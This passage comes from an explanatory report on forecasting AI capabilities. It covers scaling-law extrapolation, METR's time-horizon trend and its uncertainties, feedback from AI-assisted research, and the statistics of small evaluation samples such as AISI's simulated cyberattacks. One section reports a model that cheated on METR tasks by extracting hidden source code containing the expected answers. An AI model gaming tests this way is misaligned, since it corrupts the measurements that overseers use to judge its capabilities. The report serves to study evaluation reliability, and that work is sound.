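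Loss could still help a developer that has already found a dangerous ability in one model. The developer should suspect the same ability in other designs trained on the same text as they approach that model's loss, even if they are much smaller. A competitor that trains on different data can't apply that loss value to its own models.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

Predicting the score of one particular model may be less useful than estimating how high models with a given amount of compute can score after good post-training. The upper boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimate, which 98% of models stay below, follows an S-shaped curve in pretraining compute:

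boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log C)

The boundary starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. The method for fitting the constants penalises a model above the boundary 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2% of the models lie above the fitted boundary.

To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On average, the share of new models below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a baseline that ignored compute and used a fixed score for each test. The boundary was stable on four of the six tests, but too many new models exceeded it on competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, because training methods had improved.

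The 2.2-point error is in the share of models below the boundary, not in their scores. If 96% of new models stay below the boundary instead of the expected 98%, twice as many exceed it, and those are the models that matter most for risk. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so their results show how long a boundary stays valid for familiar amounts of compute, but not how high it will be for larger ones.

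### Forecasts made in advance and checks on existing models

None of these studies included a dangerous task, such as a long cyberattack or a laboratory procedure. They also measured distance in different ways, so a larger number in the table does not necessarily mean a better method.

| Method | What must already be visible | Furthest test | Multi-step tasks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, through loss (Krajewski and colleagues) | Losses and scores of smaller models | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Maths word problems, programming |
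| Direct fit to compute (Krajewski and colleagues) | Smaller models at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Maths word problems, programming |
| Compute and prompt length (Montgomery and colleagues) | Scores of other models at several prompt lengths | 13 times the compute | Maths problems |
| Shared ability dimensions (Ruan and colleagues) | The new model's scores on standard tests | Models released within about four months | Agent tasks, on existing models only |
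| Predictor trained on test records (Ye and colleagues) | Results of other models and on other tasks | New families on new tasks | Arithmetic |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | First 20% of the training run | The rest of the run, five times the compute | None among the ten tests reported separately |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions and early results | 18 times the compute, within a run | Competition maths and programming |
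| Upper boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Many earlier models with similar compute | The next three months, with no increase in compute | Competition maths |

Nearly all these tests used models whose scores already existed. Holding out the larger models prevents the most obvious kind of cheating, but researchers still choose the formula, the tests and the cutoff between small and large models. They may pick ones that happen to work for the held-out models, even without meaning to. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was based on smaller training runs, as a real forecast must be, but the company published it together with the result.

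Ruan and colleagues came closest to making a public forecast. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released by 1 September, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit the formulas. The predictions were accurate on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat inaccurate on GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, but still better than predictions based on compute.

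This tested whether the relation between scores on standard tests and performance on other tasks would hold for new models. It did not forecast timing, because Ruan and colleagues needed each model's standard test scores before they could apply the formulas. They had also published formulas for the two agent tests, but the results they report for new models cover only shorter tasks.

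## How do small errors grow when a trend is projected forward?

Researchers have tested most methods for predicting task scores on models with less than 20 times the compute of the models used to fit the methods. Forecasting when a dangerous ability will arrive often requires looking further ahead. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 125-fold in three years. Over that range, errors too small to notice in the fitted data can move a forecast by a year or more. Errors grow because the constants in the fitted curve are uncertain, the curve may have the wrong shape, and progress in AI may change the speed of further progress (called feedback).

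### How a fitted line drifts away from the truth

The effect of uncertain constants is easiest to calculate for a straight line. Suppose a forecaster plots the scores of n models against x, the base-10 logarithm of their training compute, and draws the line that fits best. By chance, some scores lie above the true trend and others below it, so the fitted line is slightly off too. The typical size of its error at a chosen point x* is the standard error of the predicted mean:

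SE = s·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical distance of the scores from the line, x̄ is the average of the models' x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and the other term reflects uncertainty about its slope. The line in effect pivots around x̄, so a small error in its slope has no effect on the prediction there but a larger effect farther away.

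Suppose five models used 10^20, 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and their scores typically lie 3 points from the line. The average x is 22 and Sxx is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, which gives these standard errors:

| Training compute | Standard error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (middle of the data) | 1.3 points |
| 10^24 FLOP (largest model in the fit) | 2.3 points |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.0 points |
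| 10^28 FLOP | 5.8 points |

With only five models, s is uncertain, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors in each direction. That is 4 points either way in the middle of the data and 19 points at 10^28 FLOP.

Adding a sixth model at 10^22 FLOP would leave the standard error at 10^28 almost unchanged, but adding one at 10^25 would cut it from 5.8 to 4.1 points, because a wider range of compute gives a more precise estimate of the slope. However, the model at 10^25 would need ten times the compute of the largest one so far.

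In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues apply similar reasoning to scaling laws for loss. An error in the middle of the range of sizes distorts an extrapolation less than an error near either end, so they propose accepting larger errors in the middle and using the tuning budget nearer the ends. They have not yet tried this in practice.

### Fits that agree only near the data

Scaling laws for loss are harder to extrapolate than a straight line because they include a floor, the irreducible loss, which the data may barely constrain. Lourie and colleagues showed this by fitting the same law to independent samples, each based on 128 training runs at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied widely between samples.

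Two invented curves show how this happens. C is compute, measured as a multiple of the smallest run:

L₁ = 1.70 + 1.30/C^0.150

L₂ = 1.90 + 1.10/C^0.193

Between C = 1 and C = 100, the curves differ by less than 0.02 nats, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. At C = 1,000,000, they predict losses of 1.86 and 1.98. Lowering the loss by the difference between these predictions, starting from that point on the first curve, would take roughly 2,400 times as much compute.

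Uncertainty about the floor can even reverse a practical decision. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a language model within a steady range, and they can come before the main processing steps (pre-norm) or after them (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs and found that pre-norm did better at every size they explored. When they extrapolated with a separate floor for each design, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm eventually, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favour pre-norm, partly because it does better close to the data, where the curves are most reliable.

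The small-scale laws extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude. Longer projections are less reliable, and adding more runs at the same small sizes is an inefficient way to improve them, because the floor is hard to detect until the curve starts to level off.

### From a misread score to a wrong date

A forecaster who wants a date has to turn an error in a score into an error in time. Suppose that success on a task follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If they rise by k for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor of G each year, the number of years until a model with success rate p gives way to one that succeeds half the time is

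T = −ln(p/(1 − p)) / (k·log₁₀ G)

For a current success rate of 1%, the log-odds are −4.6. With a slope of 3 and fivefold growth in compute, T is 4.6/(3 × 0.70), or about 2.2 years. Small changes to the inputs give quite different answers:

| Success rate today | Slope k | Time until 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 26 months |
| 3% | 3 | 20 months |
| 1% | 2 | 39 months |
| 1% | 4 | 20 months |

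An S-curve is so flat at the bottom that a small error in the measured success rate causes a large error in the predicted date. Reading a 1% success rate as 3% brings the predicted date forward by about six months, while the same two-point error near the middle of the curve, reading 48% as 50%, would move it by two weeks. An early warning would have to come from the bottom of the curve, but a small test can't reliably distinguish 1% from 3%.

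Misjudging the slope causes a larger error. At a success rate of 1%, assuming a slope of 2 instead of 4 delays the predicted date by about twenty months. The forecaster could tell these slopes apart by testing a model with a tenth of the compute. That model would succeed about once in 730 attempts if the slope were 2, and about once in 5,400 if it were 4. Few evaluations of long tasks include enough attempts to detect either rate.

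The first date in the table would also move, from 26 months to 38, if compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold. All these figures are based on a logistic curve, but success on real tasks sometimes stalls, jumps or reverses.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend used to predict when AI will gain new abilities comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself often works several times faster.

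METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity experts to do tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

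p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The constants h and β are specific to each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

When β is low, a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. If it had succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the rest of its curve had shifted to match, its published 50% horizon would have been about 17 hours, or 40% longer.

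One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a January note on the method's limits that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

### Three doubling times and three dates

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise the trend by its doubling time, the time a horizon takes to double. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

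A target of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, is 3.8 doublings away from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Counting from February 2026, the three rates give these waiting times:

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Until 167 hours | Until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 32 months |
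| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | 48 months |

The projected trend reaches a one-month horizon in January 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, depending on the year the fit starts. The gap between the earliest and latest dates is 14 months for the one-month horizon and grows to 26 months for the one-year horizon. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon 13 to 20 months away.

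An error in the starting level shifts every projected date by the same amount. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours instead of 12, the trend reaches each target one doubling time later than projected, whether the target is a month of work or a year. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, shifts distant dates more than near ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began improving faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Which period of data a forecast should use depends on whether that change lasts. If it does, including older data will make the estimated pace too slow, but if it fades, a fit to the recent data alone will predict dates that are too early. Epoch AI warns that the faster pace may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to check, because it was probably driven by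 reinforcement learning, which suits programming and mathematics.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January what the best time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent, faster rate was the right one to use. Weeks later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative.

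The choice of tasks also affects the slope. METR's January update enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The projected date for a one-month horizon therefore moved about four months earlier, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

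A programming choice had a smaller effect. Until March 2026, METR's fitting software included a penalty that made every success curve a little too shallow. According to METR (2026), removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut in the starting level delays projected dates by about a third of a doubling time, or six weeks at the 131-day rate. The penalty tended to raise the results of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it also made the trend slightly too steep. The three doubling times in the table predate the correction, but the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came after it.

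Some errors in the data shift a trend line without changing its slope much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty about the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the tasks are twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same.

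ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the doubling time and that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The check also deals only with how to treat the human times, not with which years to include in the fit, and the choice of years more than doubles the doubling time.

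### Too few long tasks

As models improve, METR has fewer tasks left that can measure them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, so there is almost no data to constrain the upper end of a strong model's success curve.

The starting point of a projection is itself uncertain. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729. Before METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper limit was higher, at more than four times the estimate. For the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from one end of that interval instead of the other moves the projected date of a one-month horizon by almost 16 months, more than the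 choice between the 89-day and 196-day trends does.

A handful of tasks can strongly affect a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the collection, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how heavily the estimate depends on a few tasks.

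Errors in the human times don't fully cancel either. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of untimed estimates within a factor of four. In data this noisy, METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction lowers the result for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

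In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The two ends are 2.7 doublings apart, which is almost a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR published the result with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A month later the scoring rules alone produced a wider range. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

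| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but it meant using the trend to interpret a measurement that would normally be used to test it.

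METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented new evaluations of public models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes far longer tasks than those in the original collection, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should help narrow the intervals, but timing people on work that takes weeks is expensive.

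### When the curve has the wrong shape

A confidence interval measures uncertainty on the assumption that the chosen kind of curve is right. If that assumption is wrong, more data of the same kind can make the interval narrower without bringing it closer to the true value.

METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which does not fit very well on easy tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. To accommodate those failures, the fitting method makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the point of 50% success towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed record was strictly better than the real one, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Across a range of reasonable curves, the estimate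 for this model varied by a factor of about 1.5.

The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds an equal amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. They replaced ln t with a function that can rise faster in some places than in others, and fitted its shape to the data. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Their version also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's method did.

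According to Nguyen and Fithian, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's estimated horizon in 2023 was about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reached an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed the range where difficulty rises slowly in those two years. Some of the doublings in the 131-day trend may therefore have required relatively little additional ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result weakens the assumption that the next doublings will take as much additional ability as the last ones. Nobody has enough data beyond 30 hours to know whether the relationship between task length and difficulty stays straight, flattens or steepens there.

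METR compared three shapes for the growth of horizons over the years, using models up to March 2025: a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The exponential fitted best. That doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR does not fit an S-curve to the trend because it has seen no slowing so far, and small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where growth levels off. A forecaster who uses the exponential in effect assumes that growth won't level off soon enough to affect the forecast.

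The trend may also apply only to the kind of work that METR measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such projections with data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research. He reports that the length of real tasks the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and benchmarks tend to use problems that a program can mark. The data cover only four months at one company, and Naam had little comparable information from Anthropic, but his comparison tests whether benchmark trends hold in practice, which most projections do not.

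In its November evaluations, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in well-specified software tasks may be a poor guide to abilities that depend on judgement.

### Errors that grow exponentially

Some systems are far harder to predict than any of these trends. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from an earlier printout, which had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and within two simulated months they no longer resembled each other.

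The central feature of chaos is sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Two almost identical starting points lead to paths that move apart exponentially until they differ as much as two paths chosen at random. The equations contain no randomness, so anyone who knew the starting point perfectly could predict the outcome. But if the error doubles every four days, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only four days, and measuring ten times as precisely extends it by about 13 days.

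Small errors in an extrapolated trend need not grow chaotically. If horizons grow exponentially and the first measurement is 20% too high, the forecast is still 20% too high after ten doublings. An error in the growth rate accumulates, but the error in the predicted date grows only in proportion to how far ahead that date is. Halving the uncertainty about the doubling time roughly halves the uncertainty about the date, so better measurement helps much more here than in long-range weather forecasting.

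Individual training runs can be sensitive to tiny differences, as the experiments with random seeds showed, but the average over many models may still be predictable. A capability trend could become much harder to extrapolate if the capabilities it produced changed the pace of further progress.

### When progress changes its own speed

AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI, so better models may speed up the creation of still better ones. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. In a simple model of these two effects, each doubling of the horizon makes research m times as fast, while the next doubling requires d times as much research. Each doubling then takes r = d/m times as long as the one before.

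If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, progress accelerates, and if r is above 1, it slows. Starting from a doubling time of 131 days, small differences in r lead to these results:

| Ratio r | First two doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 275 days | 5.7 years |
| 1.0 | 262 days | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 249 days | 2.3 years |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only 26 days apart, a gap far too small to detect with METR's intervals. The slowest case takes more than twice as long as the fastest to complete ten doublings. When r is 0.9, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 1,310 days. No real process can do that, so the formula must fail before then, but it can't be used to work out when.

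Past data don't determine r precisely. If r were 0.9, the doubling time would halve over about seven doublings, and there were nearly eight between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's shorter doubling-time estimates for recent years could reflect that kind of feedback, but they could equally reflect a one-time gain from reasoning models, after which growth would continue at a new steady rate.

METR looked for more direct evidence in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The investigators attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI in research and were confident that faster growth in training compute was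 not the reason.

If time horizons also grew twice as fast, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 66, and the one-month horizon would arrive in 8 months instead of 16. That would be a larger change than almost any of the statistical corrections. But the index combines benchmark scores, and a given rise in it need not correspond to a fixed number of doublings in task length.

METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the headline figure. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that the true acceleration on well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of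 AI from other causes.

Staff interviews and surveys support the finding, but they also suggest that the effect is much smaller on overall progress than on individual work. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only roughly doubled. They may have overestimated their gains, as people often do when they rate themselves, or other factors, such as the computing power available for experiments, may limit how much faster individual work speeds up overall progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

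RSI in the title of thezvi's article stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. A doubled pace is not enough to support that projection, which also requires r to be below 1 and stay there. One year of faster progress at one company doesn't establish this, because a single step up to a new steady rate would look the same. Forecasts of the feedback have been poor so far. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

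## What can a small evaluation sample show?

A projected trend depends on the scores it starts from, and the tests most relevant to risk are often the smallest. METR has few long tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two full simulated cyberattacks. When a model makes only a few attempts, chance can make it look incapable or make steady progress look like a jump. Evaluators can use a formula to calculate how much uncertainty this leaves in a result, which they can't do for most forecasting errors.

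### Ten attempts at one simulated attack

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on its simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

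The newer version looks twice as reliable, but ten attempts can't establish that. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the number of successes k in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish exactly five of ten attempts 25% of the time. It would finish three or fewer 17% of the time and six or more 38% of the time, so the same model could easily produce either of AISI's results.

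A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result. The exact method, also called Clopper-Pearson, finds each end separately. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

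Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Together, the two versions finished 9 of 20 attempts. If someone split those 9 successes and 11 failures at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), so the results are compatible with no change. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

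Another result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer version finished AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version had never finished it.

The average number of completed steps also helps in comparing models. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the corporate network in none of its ten attempts and the first version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten, a gap that could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21). Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and that version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The average uses more of the data than the number of finished attempts does, because an attempt that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

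The date of the first recorded success on a task depends partly on how many attempts evaluators give each model. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. If earlier models had only a few attempts, dating a capability by its first recorded success may therefore place it one or more models too late.

More attempts would narrow the interval for this simulation, but they wouldn't show how the model performs on other networks. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

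### What zero successes leave open

Evaluators often have to judge a dangerous capability from a record that contains only failures. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
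| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If an event never occurs in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. This is known as the rule of three. The bound is one-sided because a rate can't fall below zero. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 0 of 10 reaches a little higher than the one-sided bound, to 31%.

If an attack on a model succeeds 3% of the time, a test of 100 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of recording no successes. An attacker who made the same number of attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

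The bound describes an unfavourable case, and the true rate may be much lower. A Bayesian calculation weighs all the possible rates. It starts from a prior, meaning how likely each rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates seemed equally likely, then after 100 failures there is about a 50% chance that the next 100 attempts include a success. That prior assumes a fairly high chance of success, and an evaluator with good reason to expect failure would get a lower figure. Even so, 100 failures are weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

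### How a short test can create a jump

A test with few items can make a steady rise look sudden. Suppose that three models, each larger than the last, have true success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% on a test with 50 items:

| True success rate | Expected number of correct answers | Chance of a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |

Each model is ten times as successful as the one before, but there is a 58% chance that the first two both score zero. If they do, the capability will seem to appear between the second model and the third, which will almost certainly score above zero. The lowest score above zero on this test is 2%, so a single attempt at each item can't measure progress below that level.

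*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used repeated sampling to measure success rates below this floor. In its method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly until a set number of answers pass, usually one or two. If it takes K answers to get r passes, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers stopped after about 100,000 answers if a model still hadn't succeeded, so they could detect rates as low as about 0.001%.

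With this method, Hu and colleagues found that small models were improving steadily at success rates around 0.001%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted a formula to all but the largest. The formula has the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues later used for compute, with the number of parameters in its place. For the largest model, it gave these predictions:

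| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the best of the four. These results came from fitting a separate curve to each question, while a single curve for the whole test gave errors of 9% to 21%. The emoji task is a standard example of an emergent ability, and even the largest model would have an 88% chance of scoring zero if it tried 50 such questions once each. A prediction within 19% is therefore far more informative than an ordinary test score, although the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

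Some tasks remained hard to predict even with this much sampling. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success rates grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more effective internal mechanism takes over as models grow, but they call their check of this idea superficial. They fitted curves to these tasks only after they had the results.

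PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. Each attempt must also take little compute. At 100 million tokens each, 100,000 attempts at AISI's simulated attack would take 10 trillion tokens, about seven times the number used to train Chinchilla. Sampling on this scale is practical for short programs but not for the long tasks that matter most for risk.

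Gaps between models, like those in the GPT-3 series, can also make a smooth rise look abrupt. Suppose success follows a logistic curve, and someone tests five models, each trained with about three times as much compute as the last. The scores might be 1%, 4%, 17%, 48% and 80%. A developer who had trained only the first and last models would see a jump from 1% to 80%. Adding test questions would make those two scores more precise but would not show what happened between them.

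A trend fitted to only a few models also has an uncertain slope. AISI estimated that, before Mythos Preview, the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore did not depend on a single model, but this check can't show whether the next model will follow it.

### A trial in which few people finished

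Small samples also limit what experiments with people can show about AI's effect on risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.

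The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Two more successes would have given the language-model group the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been.

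The trial would have been large enough if more people had succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

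Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the model and its prior. The probability of any benefit is about 86% under the same model. This null result is consistent with either no effect or a sizeable one, but it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect from those language models unlikely.

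The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But its result is consistent with the records of partial progress, in which participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

The trial ended in August 2025, so its result applies to the models of that time, however wide or narrow the interval. Participants also varied in how well they used the models, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for help. The result is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much a later model could help a skilled user.

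### From hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

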